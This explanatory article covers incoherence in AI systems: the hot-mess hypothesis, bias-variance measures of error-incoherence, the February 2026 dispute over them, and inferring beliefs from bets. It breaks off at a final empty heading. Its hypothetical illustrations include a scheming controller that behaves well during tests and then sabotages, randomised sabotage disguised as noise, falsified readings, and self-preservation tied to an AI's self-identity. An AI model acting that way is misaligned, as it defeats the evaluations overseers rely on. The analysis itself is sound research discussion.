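# Incoherent Beliefs and Incoherent Goals in AI Systems

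## What are incoherent beliefs, incoherent goals and unstable actions?

An AI system is incoherent when its beliefs, goals and actions do not fit together. It may give two probabilities for the same event, prefer outcomes in a circle (A to B, B to C and C to A), or act against its own estimate of what is best. This matters to AI safety because a well-known argument for catastrophic risk assumes coherence. In that argument, a superintelligent AI whose goal differs slightly from what people want would pursue that goal relentlessly, and would take power because power helps with most goals. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, disputed the assumption and proposed the hot-mess hypothesis that more intelligent systems behave less coherently, so their failures will look more like industrial accidents than like pursuit of a wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The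 Hot Mess of AI*, looked for this pattern in the errors of language models. A reply from February 2026, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that the paper used "incoherence" for both a technical measure and the ordinary idea, and that a system could score as very incoherent on the measure while pursuing a harmful goal effectively.

Even in its ordinary sense, incoherence covers several faults. A system's beliefs or goals can be unsettled, or it can fail to act in line with them. These faults can differ in how they affect whether the system is dangerous.

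### Beliefs, preferences and the rule that joins them

A belief is what a system takes to be true or likely, as its reports, internal states or choices show. Having a belief in this sense does not require consciousness. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a model's belief about an event as a single hidden number between 0 and 1. They ask the model many differently worded questions about one case, infer the number from some of the replies, and check whether it predicts the others. If it does, "belief" is a useful description of the model's behaviour, regardless of its internal workings. If no single number fits the replies, they are incoherent.

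That number is a probability, the usual scale for degrees of belief. If a system gives a probability of 0.3 that a pump is faulty, it treats a fault as about as likely as drawing a red ball from a bag of three red balls and seven white ones. Probabilities have to obey rules. The probabilities of "faulty" and "not faulty" must add up to 1, and "the pump or the valve is faulty" cannot be less probable than "the pump is faulty". In *Coherence*, the philosopher Alex Worsnip describes breaches of such rules as formal clashes, because anyone can spot them from the pattern alone. For example, someone who knows nothing about pumps can still see that a system is wrong to give 0.7 to a fault and 0.4 to no fault, because the two add up to 1.1.

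Beliefs can also be disconnected without contradicting each other. A fragmented world model is a picture of the world whose parts work separately but are not connected. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports an example from Anthropic's research on its model Claude. One mechanism in Claude supplies the fact that bananas are yellow, and an unconnected mechanism confirms that the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true. Nobody will notice the separation as long as both give the right answer, but either could fail without the other.

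A preference ranks one outcome above another, and a system can reveal it in what it says or chooses. Preferences can also be inconsistent because of their form alone. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' choices, describes a case in which a model prefers A to B and an improved version of A to A, yet prefers B to the improved version. No ranking of the three options fits those choices. A goal is broader than a preference. It is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about across varied circumstances. For example, a controller whose goal is to keep a plant running will reroute the flow when a valve sticks, and call for a repair if rerouting fails.

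Action selection is the step from beliefs and preferences to a particular act. The textbook rule is to maximise expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes the procedure as averaging the values of each act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability given that act, and choosing the act with the highest average. When every outcome is a loss or zero, this means choosing the act with the smallest expected loss.

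Take a system that watches a pump and must decide whether to shut it down. A needless shutdown costs 1, a missed fault costs 9, and a correct decision costs nothing. Call the probability of a fault *p*. Shutting down is a mistake only if the pump is sound, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × 1. Leaving the pump running is a mistake only if the pump is faulty, so its expected cost is *p* × 9. The two are equal when

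1 − *p* = 9*p*, which gives *p* = 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1.

Above 0.1 the system should shut the pump down, even if a fault is still unlikely. At *p* = 0.3, shutting down has an expected cost of 0.7, while leaving the pump running has an expected cost of 2.7. In general, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a missed fault. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to twenty kinds of case, including machine failure, in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*.

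The wording of the problem should not change the answer. Smolin and Wilder gave models the same threshold in three ways: as a stated cut-off of 10 per cent, as a missed event that is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and as a bet that gains nine points if the event happens and loses one if it does not. Anyone who simply minimises expected loss should act the same way in all three cases.

### Three faults behind one erratic log

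Suppose engineers replay one set of sensor readings to the pump controller ten times. The controller shuts the pump down eight times and leaves it running twice. At least three different faults could have produced these results.

The belief may be unstable. In eight of the runs, the report describes vibration "at 150 per cent of normal", and the controller estimates the probability of a fault at 0.3. In the other two, the report describes the same measurement as "half as high again as normal", and the controller estimates the probability at 0.05. Since 0.05 is below the threshold, leaving the pump running is the right action given that belief.

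Alternatively, the goal may be unstable. The controller gives the fault a probability of 0.3 in every run, but in two of the runs the costs swap, so that a needless shutdown costs 9 and a missed fault costs 1. The threshold for shutting down then rises to 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, and the pump stays on because 0.3 is below it.

The controller's belief could also stay at 0.3 and its costs at 1 and 9, but it still leaves the pump running in one attempt out of five. Neither its beliefs nor its costs justify this, so the fault is in how it selects actions.

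| | Probability of a fault | Cost of needless shutdown | Cost of missed fault | Threshold | What the rule recommends | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound run | 0.3 | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | Shut down | Shut down |
| Belief shifts | 0.05 | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | Leave running | Leave running |
| Costs swap | 0.3 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | Leave running | Leave running |
| Action selection fails | 0.3 | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | Shut down | Leave running |

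*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent in the same way, into a belief about the current state, a structure of preferences and a mechanism that turns both into an act. The paper points out that failures in the three parts can produce similar behaviour but need different repairs. In the pump example, if action selection goes wrong at random in one attempt out of five, the engineers can run the controller three times and take the majority, which reduces the failures to about one in ten. Repeating the run does not fix the unstable belief, because all three runs on the unlucky wording will return 0.05. It is hard to find out which repair a real system needs, because a log of acts does not record the beliefs and costs behind them.

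The parts can also interfere with one another. Yamin and colleagues ask a model for a probability based on the evidence alone, then give it the same evidence together with the costs, and measure how far the probability moves. It should not move, because the cost of a shutdown does not affect whether the bearings are worn. If it does, the fault is in the belief, even though mentioning the costs triggered it. They separately count how often the model's choice contradicts the probability it gives in the same reply, which is a fault in the step from belief to action.

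A change in beliefs or goals is not in itself a sign of incoherence. A controller is working correctly if it raises its estimate from 0.05 to 0.3 after a new vibration reading, or adopts new costs because the plant's owners revised them. The changes in the pump log are suspicious only because the evidence and the instructions stayed the same.

### Error and misalignment

A coherent belief can be false. A controller with a broken sensor might estimate the probability of a fault at 0.02 however and whenever it is asked, even while the pump is failing. An incoherent controller may also be right some of the time, since 0.3 could be an excellent estimate even if the same controller also produces 0.05. Worsnip notes that the demand for coherence, as most philosophers understand it, is neutral about which of two clashing attitudes to give up. The controller could become coherent by settling on either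 0.3 or 0.05, but settling on 0.05 might leave it reliably wrong. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work. They trained models to act on the models' own estimates without correcting those estimates against the true outcomes, so their scores measure coherence and not accuracy.

A coherent goal, likewise, can be good or bad. A second controller in which the swapped costs were permanent would leave the pump running every time at 0.3, and each decision would have an expected cost of 2.7 by the owners' reckoning. The erratic controller in the log, with eight shutdowns and two lapses, averages 1.1. The second controller's expected cost is more than twice as high because it makes the wrong choice consistently. This is why coherence worries people who fear that AI will acquire bad goals, and why some of them find a degree of incoherence comforting.

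*Incoherent Values?* accordingly lists reasonable values and coherent values as separate conditions for trusting an autonomous agent. Sohl-Dickstein calls an AI misaligned if it narrowly pursues the wrong goal or if it pursues no consistent goal. More commonly, "misaligned" means only that an AI has a goal other than the one its makers intended. In this narrower sense, the second controller is misaligned but fully coherent, while a controller that has the right costs but errs one time in five is incoherent but not misaligned.

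### Why one model gives several answers

Language models add a source of variation that an ordinary pump controller lacks. Given some text, a model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that software generates text by sampling a token from this distribution, adding it to the text, and running the model again for the next. If the word "run" has a probability of 0.2 when the model makes the decision, the pump will stay on in about one attempt out of five, even with the same model, prompt and evidence. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software always takes the most likely token. Yamin and colleagues observe that users of commercial models often cannot set the temperature.

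Sampling can also change the belief. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and sampling produces that reasoning too. Smolin and Wilder tested the effect of this in two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2. For each case, they sampled several openings of reasoning about how likely an event was, then drew several probability estimates from each opening. Estimates that shared an opening were more alike than estimates that did not. Over 30 cases in each subject area, with 25 estimates per case, the choice of opening typically accounted for about half of the variation in the estimates. A copy of a model that leaves the pump running may therefore have reached a probability estimate of 0.05 through an unlucky line of reasoning, then acted correctly on that estimate. Sampling can make a belief, a goal or an action unstable, depending on which of them the random draw changes.

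A single reply is therefore weak evidence of what a model believes. Yamin and colleagues average five replies to get a reference probability. They also measure how much replies to the same prompt vary, so that they don't mistake ordinary variation for a change in belief. The hot-mess measurements by Hägele and colleagues are also based on variation between repeated attempts by one fixed model.

### Which system is incoherent?

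Suppose two copies of one model watch the same pump, and one puts the fault at 0.3 and the other at 0.05. Each may be consistent with itself. There is a contradiction only if the two count as one system, and with language models that is an open question. *The Artificial Self* (2026) lists six things that people may mean by "the AI":

- the weights, which are the numbers that training has fixed;
- a persona, or pattern of character;
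- a single conversation;
- a scaffolded system, meaning the model together with its tools, prompts and memory;
- a lineage of successive models;
- all the copies running at one time.

The hardware is a poor candidate for what holds an AI's beliefs and goals. Beckmann and Butlin point out that one chip may serve many conversations at once, while a single conversation may move between data centres in different states. They find more promise in the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, instead ties an AI's "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to the thread of a conversation, so the same interlocutor persists even if the service switches models halfway through. Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment suggests that beliefs belong partly to the model and partly to the instance. Replies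 from one line of reasoning helped to predict decisions made after a different line, so copies of a model share beliefs to some extent. But replies from the same line generally predicted those decisions better.

Personas also make it harder to say what holds the beliefs and goals. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to. They think it sensible to attribute beliefs and goals to the character but risky to attribute them to the underlying model, much as a novelist can write two people who disagree without being confused. According to The Decoder, Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, has made a similar point by describing a book that praises pizza on one page and pasta on another. It makes no sense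 to ask which food the book really prefers. Unlike a book, however, a model may operate a plant's pumps. If the same weights produce a cautious character in one conversation and a reckless one in the next, the plant's owners have an inconsistent controller, whether philosophers count one mind or several.

Where an AI draws the boundary of its self can change its goals. *The Artificial Self* gives the example of self-preservation. An AI that identifies with its weights might try to stop anyone from altering them. One that identifies with its persona might accept new weights and try to get its own transcripts into the next model's training data. Two copies of one model that draw the boundary differently could work against each other even if each pursued a consistent aim.

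The boundary also matters to engineers, because a scaffolded system can be more coherent than the model inside it. Yamin and colleagues built such a system from two models. The first checks whether a problem states both costs, and if it does, the second makes the decision. For five of the six base models they tried, this arrangement got more cases right from start to finish than any single model did. For the pump, a simpler program could ask the model once for the probability of a fault, store the answer, and compare it with 0.1 in ordinary code. The model would be as erratic as before, but the controller could no longer swap the costs or ignore its own estimate. The engineers would then only have to worry about whether the model interprets the evidence correctly.

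## What do studies of AI as a "hot mess" measure?

The hot-mess hypothesis began with a survey of opinion. In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein recruited fourteen people he knew, all of whom held a doctorate or were working towards one. Most had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them wrote lists of well-known machine-learning models, non-human organisms, famous people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people, one of whom had also written a list, ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the raters his hypothesis, and he asked each for only one ranking so that nobody could adjust one to fit the other.

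He then averaged the ranks. Within each group (living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models), entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Machine-learning models ranked lowest for coherence, well below living creatures of similar estimated intelligence. Raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. The trend was still larger than the statistical uncertainty in the averages, but such wide disagreement could mean that the six people who ranked coherence were not all judging the same property.

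### Two properties in one question

Sohl-Dickstein phrased the coherence question in three ways to make it clearer. He asked how well one could explain an entity's behaviour as trying to optimise a single fixed utility function, how well the behaviour matched a self-consistent set of goals, and to what degree the entity was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". A commenter under RobertM's post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argued that these phrasings mean different things. A single utility function suggests something that wants one well-defined thing, whereas self-undermining behaviour means that an entity's parts work against each other.

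A hospital, for example, treats patients, trains doctors, runs drug trials and tries to balance its budget. A rater who looks for one simple aim will rank it low, but a rater who looks for self-sabotage may rank it high if the departments cooperate. A man who wants above all to stop smoking but buys a packet every Friday would rank high with the first rater and low with the second. A utility function can give weight to many things, so a hospital that always traded money against lives at the same rate would satisfy even the first phrasing, but raters who sorted 60 entities from an email probably did not read it that way.

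This matters because more intelligent entities can pursue more aims. If the raters were partly ranking simplicity of purpose, they would tend to rate intelligent entities as less coherent even if those entities did not undermine their own aims. Sohl-Dickstein himself raised the possibility that crows are as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because people understand fewer of a crow's actions.

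He also conceded that a less coherent entity might be more effective. He treated an entity's effective capability as roughly its raw capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If an AI's raw capability grows tenfold while that fraction falls from 80 to 40 per cent, its effective capability still grows fivefold. A reply to his post, *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, proposed dropping the contrast between coherence and mess and instead asking how much a system influences its environment.

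Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested replacing opinions with objective measurements. For machine-learning models, he proposed measuring how much performance changes with the random seed or with small changes to the task. He had already restated his hypothesis in a footnote as a prediction about statistical bias and variance. Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, based their measurement on that version of the hypothesis.

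### Splitting an error into bias and variance

Suppose researchers ask one model the same four-option question 30 times, and option A is correct. They write each reply as four numbers, with a 1 for the option the model chose and a 0 for the others, so the correct reply is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error of a reply is the sum of its squared differences from the correct one, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong answer.

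Next they average the 30 replies. If the model chose A 12 times and each other option 6 times, the average reply is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Bias squared is the squared distance from this average to the correct reply, which is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. Variance is the average squared distance from the individual replies to their own average, which comes to 0.72. The two always add up to the average error, here 1.2:

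error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

In this case error-incoherence is 0.72/1.2 = 0.6. Other patterns of reply give very different scores.

| Replies out of 30 (A is correct) | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B 30 times | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A 12 times, B 18 times | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| A 12 times, and B, C and D 6 times each | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
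| A 27 times, and B, C and D once each | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.93 |

For a whole test, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance across all questions by the total error, so the questions a model gets wrong most often count the most. Statisticians usually estimate variance by training a model many times and comparing the results, but Hägele and colleagues use one trained model and vary only the sampling and, in some tests, the worked examples in the prompt.

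The squared-error version in the table is called the Brier score. The paper's main multiple-choice results instead use cross-entropy, which penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The paper splits cross-entropy in the same way, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Both versions gave similar trends.

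### The tests and what they found

The multiple-choice questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The researchers took 30 replies to each question, three with each of ten different sets of worked examples. Their overall estimates settled at about that number, although the estimate for any single question could still shift. For coding, they used 500 tasks from SWE-bench, in which a model has to fix a reported fault in real software. Each unit test (an automatic check on the code) counts as 1 if the new code passes and 0 if it fails. For safety, they used questions about topics such as self-preservation and willingness to accept changes to one's training objective, and counted the answer labelled "aligned" as correct.

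These tests used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, all current in summer 2025. The tests of model size used the Qwen3 family of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters.

Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence rose with the length of the response for every model. They grouped the questions by how much reasoning a model wrote on average, or by how many actions it took in the coding tasks, and computed error-incoherence for each group. The evidence from the multiple-choice safety questions is weaker than it looks, because they plotted only the sets of questions that showed a noticeable trend. They also printed a series of Sonnet 4's answers to a question about being disconnected, in which the model switched between the two options at almost every attempt, but they chose that example because its variance was among the highest in the data.

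Models reason for longer on harder questions, so the effects of length and difficulty are hard to separate. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the replies to each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer replies had much higher error-incoherence, although their accuracy was about the same. The table shows one way this can happen. With 12 right answers out of 30, error-incoherence is 0.4 if the wrong replies all choose B, and 0.6 if they are spread evenly over B, C and D.

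That possibility suggests an explanation that has little to do with the models. A chemistry question may have one wrong answer that a student can reach in two lines and two others that take a page of plausible working. Any reasoner who writes a page can then reach more answers than one who writes two lines. On this account, length and scatter are correlated because harder questions and longer arguments leave more answers defensible, and the correlation doesn't show that longer thought makes a model less coherent.

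Another of the paper's results partly supports this objection. When the researchers used the services' settings to allow more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If the length of the reasoning alone caused the scatter, error-incoherence should have risen. Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger reasoning budgets give a model more room to backtrack and correct itself, but the companies do not publish how the settings work.

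### Larger models

The relation between model size and error-incoherence is mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by the length of the largest Qwen3 model's reasoning, as a measure of difficulty, and compared models of different sizes within each group. Larger models were more accurate in every group. On easy questions, their errors were also less incoherent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose as model size increased, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions. Among the Qwen3 models, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size on both GPQA and MMLU.

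A model's error-incoherence score can rise even as its replies become less erratic. Suppose moving to a larger model cuts bias squared from 0.48 to 0.12 and variance from 0.72 to 0.36. The replies vary half as much and total error falls from 1.2 to 0.48, but error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.75 because bias squared falls by a larger proportion than variance.

The clearest rise with size came from an artificial experiment, in which the researchers trained small models to imitate an optimizer. They took a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions,

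*f*(*x*) = ½(*x* − *b*)ᵀ*A*(*x* − *b*),

whose lowest point is *b*. The matrix *A* sets the shape of the bowl, which curves fifty times as sharply in one direction as in another. An ordinary program walked downhill in steps of fixed length, and the researchers recorded 20,000 of these walks. They then trained models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict each next step, digit by digit, in the way that a language model predicts text. Finally they set the models down at new starting points and let them walk by their own predictions for 2,048 steps. Bias measured how far the average end point lay from *b*, and variance measured how widely the end points scattered.

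Bias and variance both fell as the models grew, but bias fell much faster, so variance made up a growing share of the error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. They see this as a small-scale test of whether a capable AI would pursue the wrong goal effectively or the right goal ineffectively.

RobertM replied that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a lack of propensity. A small model that gets stuck halfway down the bowl has a large bias, but it was not heading towards a different point. I think this objection limits the conclusion, since every model in the experiment trained on walks towards the correct point and none had a rival goal to learn. A commenter answered that the order in which bias and variance fall is still evidence, though perhaps weak, that models learn the right target first.

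The experiment also measures a different kind of variance from the others, because all of the scatter came from the different starting points. The software always took the most likely digit, so a model started twice from the same point would have ended in the same place both times.

### Averaging many attempts

Averaging replies should remove errors that come from variance. Hägele and colleagues tested this by collecting 320 replies from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaging the probabilities in groups of up to 32, a method called ensembling. Variance fell in proportion to 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of replies in a group, as expected from statistical theory, and bias did not change.

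For the model in the table that chose A 12 times and the other options 6 times each, bias squared is 0.48 and variance is 0.72/*E*. Error-incoherence is 0.6 for single replies, about 0.27 for groups of four and about 0.04 for groups of 32. Averaging does not reduce the error of a model that chooses B every time, because all its replies are wrong in the same way.

The example also shows that "bias" may have little to do with a wrong goal. Bias squared stays at 0.48 no matter how many replies are averaged, because the average still puts only 0.4 on A. But A has the highest average, so choosing the option with the highest average across enough replies will almost always give the right answer. Ensembling is less useful for an AI that acts in the world, since it often cannot undo one attempt to make another.

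### What can raise the score

Error-incoherence doesn't identify which fault caused the errors. The pump controller shut down a faulty pump eight times out of ten. If a shutdown counts as 1 and a lapse as 0, the average is 0.8, bias squared is 0.2² = 0.04, variance is 0.16, and error-incoherence is 0.16/0.2 = 0.8. An unstable belief, swapped costs or faulty action selection could each produce this record, so all three faults get the same score. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes a related complaint, that the paper's aggregate measure hides at least three mechanisms with different causes and different fixes.

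Permanently swapping one controller's costs made it leave the faulty pump running every time. Its error-incoherence is therefore 0, which makes it the most coherent of the controllers by this measure.

The erratic controller's score equals its success rate, as it does for any system with only two outcomes. If such a system succeeds with probability *p*, its error is 1 − *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its error-incoherence is exactly *p*. If the engineers improve the controller until it fails only once in a thousand attempts, its score rises from 0.8 to 0.999. For any single unit test in the coding tasks, error-incoherence is likewise the rate at which the model's code passes.

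By this arithmetic, more mistakes on a single yes-or-no item lower the error-incoherence score. The score therefore doesn't have to rise on harder tasks just because they cause more mistakes, though one commenter under RobertM's post thought it obvious that it would. The rise that Hägele and colleagues found over whole groups of questions is a real finding about how the errors are distributed.

The score also depends on the form of the reply. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.4 and the other options 0.2 each. If it has to choose one option at a time and samples its choice from those probabilities, its error-incoherence is about 0.6. If it can state the probabilities, and states the same ones every time, its score is 0 because its replies don't vary, even though its belief is the same. Hägele and colleagues were aware of this problem, and for their main multiple-choice results they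 asked the frontier models for probabilities. That removes the variance due to openly stated uncertainty, but a model whose stated probabilities change from one attempt to the next will still get a high score.

Some systems randomise on purpose. *Why Be Random?* traces some of the best-known arguments for doing so to game theory, and notes that AlphaZero, a championship-level Go program, randomises which moves it explores. Suppose a security program sends its one guard to a random gate out of four each night, so that a thief cannot predict the guard's location. If an examiner's answer key lists gate A as correct, the program's error-incoherence is 0.5. A program that sent the guard to gate B every night would score 0, but a thief could easily learn to avoid the guard. As another commenter on RobertM's post observed, the measure would class a player who follows an optimal mixed strategy as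 heavily incoherent, however well they play.

A harmful system could randomise too. A controller trying to wreck the pump might ignore one fault in five, chosen at random, so that its sabotage looked like noise. Its log and its score of 0.8 would match the erratic controller's.

### The exchange of February 2026

One of the paper's authors partly accepted RobertM's charge that the paper used "incoherence" in two senses. In a comment under the post, the author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the paper measured, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The author also listed two kinds of coherence that the paper had not measured: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt are related.

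Errors that are consistent with each other within an attempt could matter a great deal. Suppose that in two shifts out of ten, a controller falsifies one reading and then falsifies every later reading to match. Its error-incoherence is high because its behaviour varies across the ten shifts, even though it keeps up the same deception for hours in each of those two.

Hägele and colleagues then revised their blog post. It had offered the results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They now call the results "a piece of evidence" for this. They also replaced a heading that said scale does not imply "supercoherence" with one about the coherence of errors, and added a paragraph on the limits of their framework. The paper's abstract still draws the larger conclusion that AIs will sometimes cause industrial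 accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

The two sides continued to disagree about the effect of model size. RobertM read most of the experiments as showing that coherence stayed the same or improved in larger models, and pointed out that for Gemma 3 error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. After a commenter objected, RobertM withdrew the stronger claim that this held in almost every experiment. One of the paper's authors replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three settings, the imitation optimizer and the 2023 survey, showed incoherence clearly rising with intelligence. Only the third setting measures how a language model's answers vary across repeated attempts at the same task, and its results were mixed, so the evidence that incoherence generally rises with size is weak.

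They also disagreed about very small errors. RobertM asked why anyone should feel reassured by a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Its error-incoherence would be above 0.99, yet it would almost never fail. The author answered that this would be a much better position to be in, because any wrong goals the model pursued would not be consistent across copies or over time. That may be so if the rare failures are unrelated to each other, but a high ratio doesn't prove that they are, as the example of the controller with falsified readings shows.

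The underlying dispute is about whether trends in small models can be extended to superintelligence. RobertM saw no justification for doing so. The author replied that trends in models' errors have often held from toy systems up to capable ones, and expected such measurements to predict better than thought experiments do. A commenter suggested why the measurements might be relevant. If AI systems become highly competent before their goals are right, their failures should be consistent, because a competent system with a wrong goal will usually identify the act that best serves that goal and choose it each time. Scattered failures would therefore be at least weak evidence against the idea that competence comes first.

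Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what people intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tests. But they worry that if developers choose a poor objective, this part would come to dominate the error as better models eliminate the rest. Even by their account, a very capable AI would then consistently pursue the wrong objective.

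RobertM also complained that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, meaning AIs that behave well under observation so they can pursue another goal later. The author disagreed, saying such a system fits the framework as a case of bias because it would consistently bring about an outcome people do not want. This is correct for any test in which the unwanted outcome occurs. But RobertM wrote elsewhere in the discussion that a schemer could look both friendly and "incoherent" for as long as anyone was measuring it.

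Suppose a scheming controller shuts down the faulty pump in 980 of 1,000 trial runs and fails to in the other 20 through ordinary mistakes. Its error-incoherence in those runs is 0.98. Once the engineers stop testing, it leaves every faulty pump running, and its error-incoherence in use is 0. Both figures are accurate for the runs they cover. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge in their revised post that measuring bias and variance requires well-defined targets, which limits what they can say with confidence about hidden objectives.

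## Can an observer tell whether beliefs or goals are at fault?

An act depends on a belief and a goal together, so a record of acts rarely shows which of them went wrong. Take two people betting on tomorrow's weather. Ann gives rain a probability of 1/2 and values money equally whatever the weather. Ben gives rain a probability of 1/3, but money is worth twice as much to him on a wet day, when he has to pay for taxis. A ticket costs £4 and pays £10 if it rains, so the buyer gains £6 in the wet and loses £4 in the dry. If a pound on a dry day counts as one unit of value, the ticket is worth

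Ann: 1/2 × 6 − 1/2 × 4 = 1

Ben: 1/3 × 2 × 6 − 2/3 × 4 = 4/3

Both buy it. At £5 neither cares whether they buy, and at £6 both refuse. A bet that pays *r* pounds if it is wet and *d* pounds if it is dry is worth (*r* + *d*)/2 to Ann and 2(*r* + *d*)/3 to Ben. Ben's figure is always 4/3 of Ann's, so they rank all bets in the same order and make the same choices.

Ordinary evidence does not help an observer tell Ann and Ben apart either. If a dark cloud doubles the odds of rain, Ann's probability rises to 2/3 and Ben's to 1/2, but Ben values money more on wet days, so both will still pay the same price for the ticket. If a forecaster whom both trust completely then announces that the probability is 1/2, Ann will pay up to £5 and Ben up to £6.67. An observer can tell them apart only by fixing the belief or the value of money independently of the bets.

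The pump controller from the earlier examples raises the same problem. With a fault probability of 0.05, and costs of 1 for a needless shutdown and 9 for a missed fault, shutting down has an expected cost of 0.95 and leaving the pump running has one of 0.45. A controller that puts the fault probability at 0.3, but treats a missed fault as only 1.1 times as bad as a needless shutdown, has expected costs in almost the same ratio. Engineers who measured how strongly the controller prefers to leave the pump running could not tell from that whether its belief or its costs had changed.

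### Bets on things that matter

Economists call Ben's way of valuing money state-dependent utility, because the value of an outcome depends on which state of the world occurs. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, her indifference implies that she gives his recovery a probability of 0.9. If money is worth twice as much to her when he is well enough to enjoy it with her, the implied probability is 9/11, or about 0.82.

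Leonard Savage's 1954 theory underlies most methods for inferring beliefs from bets. He in effect chose the description in which the value of money stays fixed. According to Tsakas, Savage admitted in a letter that the problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) discusses several versions of a similar case, in which Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will cure or kill her. In one version, nothing would matter to him if she died. He will therefore stake nothing on her death, and an observer using Savage's method would conclude that he thinks it impossible. An AI that placed no value on anything after its own shutdown would likewise bet as if shutdown could never happen.

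Another version makes a steady belief look incoherent. Mr Smith gives his wife a probability of 1/2 of surviving. A prize of *x* is worth *x* to him if she lives but only √*x* if she dies, because he would become more cautious. He can bet on her death, or on an event with probability 1/10 that can happen only if she lives. With a prize of 100, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the other bet 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he chooses the less likely event. With a prize of 9, the values are 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so he bets on her death. An observer who assumed that he always bets on the event he thinks more likely would conclude that his beliefs change with the size of the prize. Dutch books, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens and so are supposed to expose incoherent beliefs, have the same problem.

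One remedy resembles the trusted forecaster. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) adds the agent's preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution to its actual ones. The hypothetical preferences show how much the agent values money in each state, so the observer can work out the belief behind its real bets. Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs something like these hypothetical preferences, and that this is a drawback because the agent has to report what it would prefer if it held a belief it does not hold, which nobody can observe as an ordinary choice.

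Tsakas uses only ordinary choices, by adding a second uncertainty. Suppose the husband has entered a drug trial with a 50 per cent chance of receiving the drug. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she does not care which treatment he had, so her bets about the treatment are trustworthy evidence of her beliefs. Say they show that she would give a probability of 0.6 to his having had the drug if he recovered, and 0.3 if he did not. Her probability of recovery, *q*, must satisfy 0.6*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.5, so *q* is 2/3. The method still assumes that she is indifferent to the treatment itself, but this is much easier to defend than assuming that she is indifferent to her husband's health.

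An agent's choices cannot even establish that its beliefs obey the rules of probability. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that preferences which fit ordinary probabilities also fit degrees of belief that break the rules. For example, a controller may choose as if it gave "faulty" a probability of 0.3 and "sound" 0.7. It would make the same choices if its degrees of belief were 0.09 and 0.49, which do not add up to 1, and it took their square roots before weighing the costs. *Realism and representations in decision theory* asks whether such descriptions are different psychologies or one psychology in two notations. The question matters in practice for a language model, because numbers like 0.09 and 0.49 could appear in its replies.

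### Any goal fits if the reasoning is bad enough

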